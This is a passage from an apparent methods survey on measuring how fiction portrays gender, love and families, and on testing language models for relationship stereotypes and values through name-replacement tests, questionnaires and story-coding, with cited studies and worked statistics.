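$$\vec{h} = \bar{v}_{\text{happy}} - \bar{v}_{\text{sad}}, \qquad s(w) = \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{h})$$

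Xu and colleagues averaged the scores in each sentence, or in each paragraph for books and film scripts. They assigned each character the scores of the sentences or paragraphs that mention them, and plotted the running total as a happiness curve, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then compared how steeply the curves of men and women rise in the stretches where both appear.

In a 97-sentence synopsis of *Cinderella*, Ella's happiness curve rises when she meets Kit, the prince, and falls when she has to leave him. Kit's curve moves less. Xu and colleagues found the same difference between female and male characters, on average, in 7,226 books from Project Gutenberg, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. They concluded that women in stories depend on men for their happiness, and named this pattern after Colette Dowling's book *The Cinderella Complex*.

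The results support a weaker conclusion, that women's fortunes, by this measure, moved more than men's, because in all three collections women's curves also *fell* more steeply when the two appeared together. The method may itself produce some of the difference. Two characters in the same sentence get the same raw score for it, so a gap between them has to come from other sentences or from the rescaling. If Martin appears in far more scenes than Ruth, his running total might cover 20 points over the book while hers covers 10. A happy reunion worth 2 points would then lift her rescaled curve by 0.2 and his by only 0.1. The character who appears less would therefore tend to look more dependent. Xu and colleagues did report the asymmetry in ten well-known films, half of them with a female lead, which counts against this explanation, but ten films are too few to rule it out.

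The happiness scores are rough as well. Their correlation with human ratings of 10,000 words was 0.53, so they account for about 28 per cent of the variation in those ratings. A word also keeps the same score regardless of context. For example, Ruth's "You were only afraid of losing me" is the happiest line in her scene with Martin, but it contains "afraid" and "losing".

One remedy is to compute the embeddings from the fiction under study, since novelists and journalists use words differently. In *Reflecting the Male Gaze* (2024), Luo, Mao and colleagues did this for 19th- and 20th-century novels. To measure how far a novel treats women as objects of visual pleasure, they combined the embeddings with a grammatical count of how often men and women are the ones who act.

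### A villain, an ironist and a redeemed captor

Authors often use words against their usual meaning, so passages where they do are a good test of an instrument. Suppose Ruth's guardian locks her in her room and says through the door, "I protect you because I love you. A loyal girl obeys." A moral word list would count this speech as expressing care, loyalty and respect for authority. An embedding would probably rate it as cheerful. The verb list might do better, since "protect" and "obey" suggest who is in control, but it would miss the locked door if the narrator mentioned it a page earlier. Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring dialogue separately from narration, as Sap and colleagues did, and by attributing each speech to its speaker. They can then examine what happens to characters who talk like this.

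An ironic narrator is harder to handle, because the misleading words are in the narration itself. For example, a narrator might write, "Martin, ever considerate, read her letters for her to save her the trouble." The words are kind but the act is not, and none of the three instruments can detect the difference. Most human coders would read this sentence correctly. With subtler irony, they would need to know the narrator's habits from the rest of the book, and some would still disagree.

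Neugarten provides a real test case for measuring the controlling hero whom the plot redeems. In many versions of the Greek myth, Hades abducts and rapes Persephone and keeps her in the underworld. Fan fiction often retells the story as a romance. Neugarten ran Riveter on 745 such stories, totaling almost 1.5 million words. Hades scored higher on power than Persephone, but the differences were small, and much the same verbs raised and lowered both characters' scores. Across all characters, men scored higher than women on both power and agency. Riveter counted 117 cases in which someone held a woman and none in which someone held a man. The tool probably missed some cases, since a count of zero is hardly believable in so much romance.

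Neugarten then checked one 551-word story, *Life of Lepidoptra*, by hand and judged 57 per cent of the power scores and 89 per cent of the agency scores correct. Some errors were mechanical. In "He shakes his head", the tool raised the power of "he" and lowered the power of "his head", but treated both as the same character, so the scores cancelled out. The more serious problem was that the story leaves open whether Hades trapped Persephone or she went willingly. She complains that he pulled her down, and he asks whether she is sure she didn't fall. A verb list can score "pull", but Hades's question can redeem him only by making the reader doubt that he pulled her.

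A small measured difference in power between two lovers is weak evidence that a story depicts an equal relationship, because it could also mean that the author has made a captor charming.

### What researchers have found about love

Novels on Smashwords are the most directly relevant because the site supplied BookCorpus. In *Decoding the Language of Love*, White (2018) interviewed Kate Blackburn, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who had studied the vocabulary of popular romance novels published there. Words such as "kiss", "sensation", "chuckle" and "moan" were common, as were words for men's bodies. Words for women's bodies were rarer. Blackburn suggested that "growl" and similar words may reinforce a script in which the man is dominant and has a primal need to seduce.

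This fits what literary critics say about the genre, but a count of "growl" doesn't show whether the heroine likes the growling, or whether it is directed at her or at a rival. The study also covered only female authors. It describes the language of one successful kind of romance, which may differ from the rest of Smashwords.

To track how romantic comedies have changed, Melissa Moore and Yotam Ophir had a program sort the dialogue of the 188 highest-grossing ones since 1980 into topics, according to The Why Axis' *How rom-com plots have changed over the past four decades*. The share of dialogue about the central couple grew, while the share about jobs and other parts of life shrank. Conflict and mixed feelings between the leads also took up more of the dialogue, typically with one partner ready to commit and the other hesitating. Physical injuries and hospital scenes increased, while talk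 of the leads' physical attractions declined.

Moore and Ophir suspect that such films teach young viewers that falling in love is inherently uncomfortable, but their counts cover only the films and don't show how viewers are affected. The rise in conflict may not be specific to love, because studios could have been asking for sharper conflict in films of every kind. Since the sample consists of commercial successes, it also can't show whether romantic comedies changed or audiences began choosing different ones.

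Research on how novelists describe men and women has mixed results. Underwood and colleagues, cited by Neugarten, found that gender divisions between characters in English-language fiction became less sharp over 170 years. Kraicer and Piper, also cited by Neugarten, found that women were still marginalised in contemporary fiction in English. Smeets compared Dutch literary novels from the 1960s and 2013 and found that the words describing men and women were still stereotypical in the later novels. A model trained on several centuries of books in many languages would be exposed to all of these patterns.

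### Love, family and justice in 96 novels

Words and verbs give little evidence of how a relationship develops. A study of relational arcs tried to trace this through 96 English-language novels from Project Gutenberg, dating from about 1850 to 1950. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the ties between characters in five-sentence passages, choosing from 48 types such as lover, spouse, relative, companion and enemy. It produced more than 120,000 labels for about 95,000 passages. Each label records a mention of a relationship, so one long marriage can account for hundreds of labels.

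The researchers grouped the types into broader categories, such as kinship, romance and alliance (which covers companions and mentors). They divided each novel into twenty equal parts and calculated the average number of labels per passage in each. The relational arc is the curve of these averages.

Romance was a fairly small part of these novels. It rose from about 0.11 labels per passage at the start to 0.15 at the end, while kinship ranged from about 0.30 to 0.47 and alliance reached 0.63. Even in the books that Gutenberg classes as love stories, romance stayed between about 0.12 and 0.18, and companionship was the most common single tie in every genre. Such novels would give a model much more text about friends and relatives than about lovers. The real gap may be smaller, since GPT-4o could label declared love more easily than unspoken love.

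The researchers also sorted the arcs by shape. In every category of tie, the most common shape was a decline, where authors mention a tie often while introducing it and less often afterwards. Romance had a comparatively large share of U-shaped arcs, which dip around the middle and recover. When the researchers excluded declining arcs, the U was the most common shape for romance in love stories. In Thomas Hardy's *Under the Greenwood Tree*, mentions of lovers dip and recover, and mentions of spouses overtake them in the last eighth of the book.

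This matches the familiar plot of separation and reunion, and is probably the best numerical evidence for that plot in older novels. But it doesn't show how often lovers are forgiven, because a sea voyage or a long dispute over a will would produce a dip in the middle just as a jealous quarrel would.

Averaged over all 96 novels, kinship was lowest about three quarters of the way through and highest just before the end, when families reckon with each other or reunite. Domestic fiction had the most kinship. In Ellen Wood's *East Lynne*, mentions of spouses outnumber mentions of lovers. Over the century, kinship declined and then partly recovered, while alliance grew, which the researchers read as a gradual shift from plots built on family to plots built on companionship. Because the 96 novels are spread over ten decades and several genres, a few unusual books could skew this trend.

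Xu and colleagues used a program to group the words that occur near the names of leading characters in film synopses. Family, career and action formed clusters for both sexes, but romance formed its own cluster only for women, and crime only for men.

Evidence on moral reward is thinner. In the 96 novels, ties of authority spiked briefly about 85 per cent of the way through, which the researchers connect with marriages, arrests and restorations. In mystery and detective stories, enmity and authority rose together near the end, as one would expect if the detective exposes the culprit and the police arrest him. In the corpus as a whole, however, enmity peaked in the final twentieth of the book, so the worst quarrels in many of these novels apparently come near the end, even if the characters then reconcile.

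None of this directly measures whether fiction punishes wrongdoing. The arrested man, for example, might be innocent. To know that a story punishes a theft, a coder has to connect the theft in chapter three with the thief's ruin in chapter thirty, which isn't possible from five sentences. For this question, it would be better to have people read fewer books, but read each one to the end, and record each serious wrong, who committed it, and what became of that character.

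Xu and colleagues found that audiences gave slightly higher ratings to films in which women's happiness rose more in men's company, and slightly lower ratings to films in which men's happiness rose more in women's. The whole statistical model explained under 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The researchers call this social endorsement, but ratings measure what viewers like, and viewers may like a film that condemns what it shows.

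### When a language model does the annotating

The relational-arcs study would have been too expensive to do with human coders, and many researchers now use language models for this kind of work. But when a model labels a passage, it also draws on what it has learned about similar passages. If a man comes to a woman's door to apologize, a model may label him her lover because such men in fiction usually are, even if this one is her brother.

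Chang, Ho and Bamman (2024), in *Subversive Characters and Stereotyping Readers*, used this tendency deliberately. They wanted a program that labels relationships as a stereotyping viewer would, so that its mistakes would show where a television series departs from convention. In *Gilmore Girls*, for example, Rory orders her mother Lorelai to go to her room. Rory is the child, but they hoped the program would label her the parent, because parents typically give that order. The same label would introduce an error into a count of the daughters in a corpus.

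The experiments also show that models draw on information from outside the passage. Given scenes from television pilots, Llama 3 70B correctly identified the relationship between two characters 24.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.7 per cent when codes replaced the characters' names. OpenAI's o1-mini dropped from 24.1 to 18.1 per cent. Answering "colleague" every time would have scored 26.5 per cent, partly because a single scene often doesn't reveal how two people are related. The models may have recognised the series or drawn conclusions from the names. Newer models would probably score higher, but they also memorise more of their training text.

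Old novels carry the same risk, since GPT-4 recalled text from books published before 1923 better than text from most modern genres. A model that has memorised how Arthur and Lancelot's friendship ends might label them as enemies too early. It is somewhat reassuring that GPT-4o gave the pair mainly companionable labels through most of the book, and that rivalry and enmity peaked only in the last tenth. The researchers warn that the model probably favours relationships stated explicitly in the text over those only implied.

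In research on what models learn from fiction, bias in the annotating model is worse than ordinary error because it can make the argument circular. Suppose a model is biased toward predicting that jealous lovers will be pardoned, and so finds too many pardons when it annotates a corpus. The researcher then tests a similar model, finds the same bias, and concludes that the model learned it from the corpus. The annotations seem to support this conclusion, but the same bias may have produced both the annotations and the test result.

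Researchers can check the model's annotations by having people code a random sample of the passages and a second sample chosen because it breaks the script, such as scenes in which Ruth shuts the door. If the model makes more mistakes on the second sample, its bias toward the script is distorting the count. Researchers can also repeat the annotation with changed names or on obscure books. Word lists and verb lists are useful for comparison because, as Neugarten points out, anyone can look up exactly which words produced a score.

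Agreement between several runs of a model is less helpful, because the same biases can produce the same answer each time. In the television experiments, Llama 3's answers with and without a worked example in its instructions agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (like alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance). The kappa between Llama 3 and o1-mini was only 0.37.

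## Testing which relationships and values a model expects

A model that labels every man at a woman's door as her lover will miscount the lovers in a corpus, but its mistakes also show what it expects. Some tests provoke such mistakes on purpose. Researchers give a model a scene or statement and a short list of possible answers, change one detail, and count how often the answer changes. Short answers are much easier to compare than stories. These tests mostly measure whether a model can predict a pattern, and are weaker evidence of what it writes by default or recommends.

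### The name-replacement test

A *name-replacement test* changes only the characters' names in a passage and records how the model's answer changes. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, applied it to film dialogue in four steps:

1. They took conversations from DDRel, a collection of film dialogue that gives each pair of characters one of 13 relation labels. "Lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" counted as romantic. The other labels included siblings, friends, roommates, colleagues and opponents. The test portion of DDRel has no romantic conversations between two men or two women, so they used 327 conversations between a man and a woman. For the gender test they dropped any with giveaway words such as "sir" or "father", which left 271.
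2. They chose about 30 first names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, according to US records). The names ranged from those that belong almost only to men, such as Jack, through mixed ones such as Peyton, to those that belong almost only to women, such as Kristi.
3. They put every pair of names from a group into every conversation, which made up to 870 versions of each.
4. They asked three chat models (Llama 2 in two sizes, and Mistral 7B) to choose one of the 13 labels. The instructions told the model that it was "an avid novel reader".

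They then compared recall, the share of the truly romantic conversations that a model labels romantic, across the different kinds of name pair.

An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a researcher has 200 romantic conversations, including the one at Ruth's door. With the names Martin and Ruth, a model labels 140 of them romantic. With Martin and Peter, it labels 104 romantic. The difference in prediction rates is

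$$\Delta = \frac{104}{200} - \frac{140}{200} = 0.52 - 0.70 = -0.18$$

or 18 percentage points. Since the same conversations appear in both conditions, the researcher can also count the answers that changed. If 44 conversations lost the romantic label and 8 gained it, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{44 + 8 - \frac{(44-8)^2}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 25 points.

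The researcher should repeat the comparison on conversations that are not romantic. Suppose the model wrongly labels 30 of 100 conversations between colleagues as romantic when the names are Martin and Ruth, and 12 when they are Martin and Peter. The names then affect how readily the model labels any conversation as romantic, which is different from how well it recognises romance when it is present.

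### What the names changed

In the 2024 test, models predicted romance less often when both names belonged to the same gender, and the drop was larger for two men than for two women. Sancheti and colleagues also replaced one character's name with "X". The smaller Llama 2 model then recognised 63.9 per cent of the romantic conversations when the other character had a White man's name, and 68.9 per cent when the name was a White woman's. The gap was wider for Hispanic names, at 62.9 per cent for men's and 70.9 per cent for women's. The model may associate women with romance, or it may treat "X" as possibly a man and predict romance less often when the other character is a man too. In the larger Llama 2 model, the rates were nearly equal, at 31.5 per cent for White men's names and 31.2 per cent for White women's.

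The comparison between groups used a second set of 80 names, each strongly associated with one gender and one group. Pairs with at least one Asian name had lower recall in all three models. In the smaller Llama 2 model, recall was lowest when both names were Asian, at 68 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent when "X" and "Y" replaced both names. Otherwise, recall was about the same for pairs from different groups as for pairs from the same group, so the test gave no strong evidence of a bias against interracial couples.

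To explain the result for Asian names, Sancheti and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a name's gender from the embeddings the model computes for it in a conversation. On names it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 99.9 per cent of the time for White names, 96.4 per cent for Black names, 80.5 per cent for Hispanic names and 53.3 per cent for Asian names. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right for 54.2 per cent of the Asian names. The model had apparently learned almost nothing about the gender of these names, although in US records at least 90 per cent of the people with each name share a gender. The researchers suggest that the model is less likely to predict romance when it has not identified a pair as a man and a woman. This may be only part of the explanation, because without gender information the model should do about as well with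 Asian names as with "X" and "Y", and it did slightly worse.

Recall was similar whether the replacement names kept the characters' original genders or swapped them, so confusion over a man's name on lines written for a woman is unlikely to explain the results. The larger gap in the evidence is that screenwriters wrote all these conversations for a man and a woman, so how models read dialogue written for two men in love is untested.

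The published scores also imply that these models were poor at the task. With "X" and "Y" as names, the smaller Llama 2 model labelled 69 per cent of the romantic conversations romantic, but it also gave that label to about 63 per cent of the others. Its accuracy was 61 per cent, lower than the 78 per cent it would have scored by answering "romantic" every time. The test is therefore better evidence that names change how readily a model assumes romance than that models fail to recognise love between men.

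### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated this test directly on current models, so the same-gender result remains a 2024 finding about three fairly small models. Later studies address some of the same questions.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Are they lovers or friends?*, asked nine newer models to name the relationship in 1,147 conversations from American and Korean films, with the characters' names replaced by letters. GPT-4o did best, giving an answer that human annotators considered highly likely for 79 per cent of the English conversations and 69 per cent of the Korean ones. Models often failed when characters did not talk the way their roles suggest. In one scene, a child tells a parent about a girl he calls his soulmate, and the parent answers like a friend. All the annotators recognised a parent and child, but Llama, GPT and Gemini models answered "siblings". GPT-4o's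 explanation was that the conversation felt "more peer-like rather than hierarchical". Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the error is consistent with a narrow idea of how parents talk.

Kim and colleagues also found a problem with collections such as DDRel, which give each pair of characters one label for a whole film. When annotators judged single conversations, 19 per cent of the film-level labels were irrelevant to the conversation. DDRel labels a husband and wife as romantic even in a scene they spend discussing a burglary, so a model that answers "colleagues" is not necessarily wrong.

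*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) found no gender effect when it swapped names and pronouns in a test of newer models. Fourteen models rated how likeable six fictional employees were from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 after the swap. The test concerned individuals rather than relationships, so a model could treat Dominic and Dominique Reyes equally, as these did, and still doubt that Dominic has a husband.

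*ProText* (2026), a benchmark of gender errors in longer texts, contains examples of that assumption in recent GPT and Gemini models. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and in the model's version the food is ready when "her husband" comes home. In another, someone writes "Emma broke up with me", and the model's summary calls Emma "his partner". These cases belong to a mixed group of unplanned gender errors that made up 2.2 per cent of the data. They show that the assumption still occurs in newer models, but there are too few of them to compare with the rates from 2024.

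### Warmth and competence

Language models may also expect certain kinds of people to fill the roles in a love story. The Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology, describes stereotypes of groups on two scales, warmth (such as being friendly or nurturing) and competence (such as being capable or independent). People tend to feel contempt for groups they place low on both scales, and these groups are more often harassed or neglected.

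In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) applied these scales to women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. They put similar questions to 97 people and to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 2. They asked how society sees each group and told respondents to leave their own opinions aside. Respondents rated how well a trait described a group from 1 to 5, picked the most fitting trait from a list, and added words of their own.

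People rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence, and so did GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. These two models also reproduced much of the rest of the human pattern, including low ratings for nonbinary people. Their ratings were higher overall, ranging from 3 to 4, while people's ranged from 2 to 4. Gemini departed from the human pattern, tending to rate groups low on one scale if it rated them high on the other.

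Human respondents, Gemini and LLaMA 2 all had "normal" among the words they added most often for heterosexuals, and both models also gave "family-oriented". Gemini gave "provider" for men and "nurturing" for women. None of the models' most frequent words for gay men, lesbians or bisexuals were about family. Human respondents most often added "confused" for both bisexual and nonbinary people, and Gemini also gave it for bisexuals.

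A model could answer such questions accurately because it knows about prejudice, so Ostrow and Lopez also asked for 50 descriptions and stories about members of each group. They used an odds ratio to measure how typical a word was of one group, comparing its probability in texts about that group with its probability in general. GPT-3.5's most distinctive word for heterosexual characters was "family". For gay, lesbian and bisexual characters, "love" was the most frequent word from both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The balance of warmth and competence words matched the human survey less closely in these texts than in the answers to direct questions.

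The stories also dwelt on hardship. A nonbinary character met with "whispers and sideways glances", and villagers condemned a bisexual one as "a deviant". These scenes depict prejudice without necessarily endorsing it, since the story may well portray the villagers as wrong. Ostrow and Lopez object that, across many stories, suffering becomes typical of these characters' lives. The prompts probably encouraged this, because a request for "a story about a bisexual character" makes sexuality sound like the subject. A different experiment, with freely written stories, is needed to find out which couples appear when the prompt doesn't specify the characters' sexuality.

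### Asking a model about its values

Researchers also ask models about values directly, using questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. One widely used theory, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Some are compatible and others conflict, as self-direction and conformity do when a daughter wants to marry against her father's wishes. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers the same five concerns as the Moral Foundations Dictionary, with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being".

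The researcher presents each statement separately, asks the model to rate it on a scale, and averages the ratings for each value. The average means little unless the model answers consistently. If a model chooses 4 when 5 means "strongly agree", it should choose 2 when the researcher reverses the scale so that 1 means "strongly agree".

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 models answered questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations consistently when the prompt changed. Rephrasing a statement or changing the punctuation at the end of the prompt left the answers acceptably consistent. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many more answers, especially from small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A questionnaire score from one ordering may therefore partly reflect a tendency to pick options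 by their position in the list.

Even consistent answers may not predict what a model does, so Jung and colleagues compared each questionnaire with a practical task. The sexism questionnaire measures hostility towards women and "benevolent" sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of men's protection. In the matching task, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers searched the letters for stereotyped words. In the racism task, models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and White users. In the moral foundations task, they gave advice on dilemmas, some from Reddit's relationship advice forum.

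None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour in its task. For sexism and racism, models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire even tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to reject openly sexist statements without changing the adjectives they use in reference letters. A correlation across 17 models is imprecise, and reference letters capture only one kind of sexism. Even so, a researcher who wants to know whether a model would advise Ruth to return to Martin should ask it for advice rather than rely on its score for benevolent sexism.

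The models' scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as people's scores do. But a model can give coherent answers that reveal little about its behaviour.

### Changing the answers to see whether behaviour follows

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* whether changing a model's survey answers also changes its judgements. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and had three models (Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B) rate them from 1 to 6. They then trained a separate copy of each model for each value. They trained the security copy, for instance, to rate every security statement 1 and all other statements as the original model had. They also trained a control copy in the same way on the unchanged ratings.

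The copies then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone recently out of debt has refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that cares less about security should be readier to blame the person who refused. Nie and colleagues measured the shift in the probabilities of the three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral):

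$$PG = \sum_{y} w_y\,\bigl(p_y^{\text{trained}} - p_y^{\text{control}}\bigr)$$

The weight $w_y$ is 1 for the verdict that a lower commitment to the value would favour, −1 for the verdict that a higher commitment would favour, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. If 5 percentage points of probability move from the verdict weighted −1 to the verdict weighted 1, the gain is 10 per cent.

Training lowered the ratings of unseen statements about the chosen value by more than two points on average. The weighted average gain on the Reddit posts was 5.08 per cent for Falcon3, 10.58 per cent for Llama and 18.50 per cent for Qwen3. For five values, including security and benevolence, training shifted judgements in the expected direction in all three models. For conformity, it did so in none of them, even though the survey ratings had dropped. The main results exclude tradition because too few posts concerned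 it, so the study is weakest on conformity and tradition, two of the values most relevant to family duty.

Wording accounts for part of the failure. Most conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint, while statements about other values more often described something to pursue. When the researchers rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the gain rose from −2.39 to 2.81 per cent in Llama and also turned positive in the other two models. Rewriting universalism statements in less active language lowered Qwen3's gain from 14.55 to −11.76 per cent. The rewrites were supposed to preserve the value being measured, so the verbs in a survey can affect the result as much as the value does.

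These results are compatible with those of Jung and colleagues. Training a model on new survey answers can shift its judgements even if its answers before that training don't predict how it will judge. The Reddit test also offered fixed verdicts, and it is unclear whether the shift would appear in longer advice or in a love story.

### What is common and what is approved

The main objection to prediction tests is that a prediction may report what is common without approving of it. Suppose that in films half of the man-and-woman pairs who talk to each other are lovers, but only one in twenty pairs of men. A conversation contains tender words that are four times as likely between lovers as between other people. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by four:

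$$\text{man and woman: } \frac{1}{1}\times 4 = \frac{4}{1}\;(80\%) \qquad\qquad \text{two men: } \frac{1}{19}\times 4 = \frac{4}{19}\;(17\%)$$

An unprejudiced reader who knew only these invented frequencies would predict romance far less often for the two men. Sancheti and colleagues hold that a fair and robust model should rely mainly on what the characters say, so changing names should make little difference. The disagreement is about whether a model should use the frequencies at all. Using them might make a model that tags film scenes more accurate, but the model would also keep missing couples who are already rare on screen.

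Stronger evidence of romance can help show whether a model is only following frequencies. If either pair exchanges vows, and such words are a thousand times as likely between lovers as between other people, the probability of romance rises to 98 per cent for the two men and 99.9 per cent for the man and woman. A model that only follows frequencies should therefore show almost no name effect in unmistakable love scenes. If a large effect remains, frequency is no longer a good explanation. A researcher could test this by sorting the conversations by how sure human readers are of the relationship.

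Neither result would show what a model approves of. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT had to assign words to two names, and gave "home", "children" and "wedding" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John. When asked "Could you be wrong?", it attributed its first answer to traditional gender-role stereotypes. The assignment shows an association, and the follow-up shows that the model can also criticise it. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating their television model's predictions only as a measure of what is typical. For example, "honey", "kids" and "clean" are among the words most distinctive of pairs the model labelled as spouses, which shows how television typically portrays marriage.

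To separate what a model expects from what it endorses, researchers can ask it about the same case twice, once about what is likely and once about what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) built 697 such cases in areas such as hiring and housing. Each presents two candidates with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race or gender. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that an employer would pick the White candidate, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should be picked. GPT-5.5 treated the two equally under both questions. Claude would have looked biased if asked only the first question, and the second question alone could not have shown whether GPT-5.5 can describe discrimination.

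Bhargava and colleagues summarised this across cases with a score that is positive when equal treatment of the candidates is more common under "should" than under "likely". The score was 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.5 it was −0.14 when the "should" question required the model to choose one candidate, and 0.02 without that instruction. Even a well-matched pair of questions can therefore differ in more than the intended word. When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models in the study favoured whichever came first, so any such test should present each case in both orders.

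The same design would work for couples, though Bhargava and colleagues did not include any. A researcher could give a model the scene at the door up to Martin's apology and ask whether Ruth will let him in and whether she should. "Yes" to the first question and "no" to the second would mean that the model has learned the usual plot but does not endorse the pardon. The researcher would then swap the names, so that Ruth is the one who followed and shouted. If the model's answers about what *will* happen change, it may only have learned that novelists treat jealous women differently from jealous men. If it answers that Ruth should forgive Martin but Martin should not forgive Ruth, the frequency of such scenes in fiction cannot justify the difference. Since stated values are a poor guide to behaviour, the researcher should also present the scene as a user's own problem and see what the model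 advises.

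## Analysing the couples and families in stories a model writes

A model may predict that a woman in a story will let a jealous man in, and advise a real woman not to, yet never put a jealous man in the stories it writes. To find out what it depicts by default, a researcher has to ask for stories, say as little as possible about the people in them, and count the kinds of couples and families that appear. Judging the counts is harder than collecting them, because the same hundred stories can look conservative or progressive depending on what the researcher compares them with.

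### Collecting and coding the stories

The prompt must leave open whatever the researcher wants to count. "Write a short love story" leaves both partners open, while "Write about a jealous husband" specifies one of them. For families, a researcher could ask for a story about a Sunday dinner, which leaves open how many parents there are, whether a grandmother lives in the house, and who cooks. Jobs, places and periods mentioned in a prompt carry associations, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

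The researcher then gives the model each prompt many times, starting a new conversation each time. In the same conversation, a model that has just written about Sarah and Tom may avoid them in its next story or continue theirs. The researcher should also record the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a very low temperature, a hundred samples can be nearly identical.

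Comparing several models and languages shows whether a pattern is specific to one model or more general. For *CroCoSyn*, Escouflaire (2026) had small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral write 25,920 film synopses in English and French. Escouflaire varied ten factors, including the genre, the period and the protagonist's gender, and collected one synopsis for every combination. A fifth of the synopses are romances, and researchers can compare the French ones with English ones that match them on every other factor. The prompts never specify the protagonist's partner.

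Llama 3 then listed the characters in each synopsis and labelled their relationships, for example as romantic, family or enemy. Escouflaire's first results cover gender and occupation rather than couples or families. In the action films, detectives and mercenaries were more often men, and journalists and hackers more often women. When the instructions described the writer as a woman, words such as "mother" and "closer" became more typical. Anyone who uses the relationship labels to count couples should check a sample by hand, because Llama 3 labelled both its own stories and Mistral's.

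People or programs then code the stories, following written instructions. For a love story, they might record each lover's gender, whether one pursues the other after a refusal, who apologises, and whether the couple are together at the end. For a family, they might record who lives in the home, who looks after the children, and how a quarrel ends. The options must include "unclear". The narrator's comments on a character's actions belong in a separate column, so that what stories depict is counted separately from what they endorse.

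Coding should also be blind, meaning that coders don't know who or what wrote a story, but this is difficult to achieve. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found that a program trained on the raw text could separate published stories from model-written ones almost perfectly. Coders who have read a few dozen of each may also learn to tell them apart, and then see tidy romances where they expect them. They could instead work from a plain list of each story's events, but they would lose the narrator's tone.

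### An invented example: 96 couples in 100

Suppose that a model writes 100 love stories. In 96 of them the couple are a man and a woman, and in the other four they are two women or two men. Another 100 stories would give a slightly different count, so the researcher should report a range. The Wilson interval suits proportions near 0 or 100 per cent:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

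Here $\hat p$ is the observed share (0.96), $n$ is the number of stories (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is 0.943 ± 0.041, or about 90 to 98 per cent. The corresponding interval for same-sex couples is 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. If all 100 couples had been a man and a woman, the simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, as if an exception were impossible. Wilson's formula gives 96 to 100 per cent.

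The interval covers only the luck of the draw with this prompt and this model. It doesn't show whether 4 per cent is a lot or a little. That depends on the standard of comparison, as the invented figures in this table illustrate:

| Standard of comparison | Same-sex couples under that standard | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Published love stories | 1% | Too many |
| Couples in the population | 3% | About right |
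| Stories by people given the same prompt | 12% | Too few |
| Equal shares for man and woman, two women, two men | 67% | Far too few |

The share also says nothing about how much the stories differ in other ways. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), Rios-Sialer borrows a measure of variety from ecology, the effective number of species. If $p_i$ is the share of stories in category $i$, then

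$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The effective number of categories is the number of equally common categories that would be as varied as the observed mix. If 96% of the couples are of one kind and 4% are of another, it is 1.18, which means almost all the couples the model writes are of one kind.

Now suppose that two models each write 100 stories, 96 of them about a couple of a man and a woman, and a coder also sorts the plots into ten types. Model A's stories are spread evenly over the ten types, which gives an effective number of 10. Model B writes about a meeting in a hospital 91 times and uses each of the other nine plots once, which gives 1.65. Both models have the same share of couples of a man and a woman, but Model B's readers mostly get the same plot. The measure also depends on the categories. If the coder had counted a meeting in the ward and a meeting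 in the canteen as different plots, Model B would have looked more varied.

### Choosing a standard

The real population is the natural standard for the couples and families in stories meant to show how people live, such as case studies for trainee nurses. The researcher has to say which population, since the mix of couples and households varies by country, age and decade. The population is a poor standard for fiction in general, because writers choose unusual people on purpose, and readers accept that crime novels contain more murders than real life.

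Only a comparison with published fiction can show whether a model copies a pattern from novels or exaggerates it, so published fiction is the right standard for judging what the model has learned from them. A model could match published fiction perfectly, though, and still leave out everyone novelists left out.

Comparing a model's stories with stories people wrote from the same prompt comes closest to a controlled experiment. The model and the people all had to invent a couple from that prompt, so differences between their couples are less likely to come from the task, though they still depend on who the people were and when they wrote.

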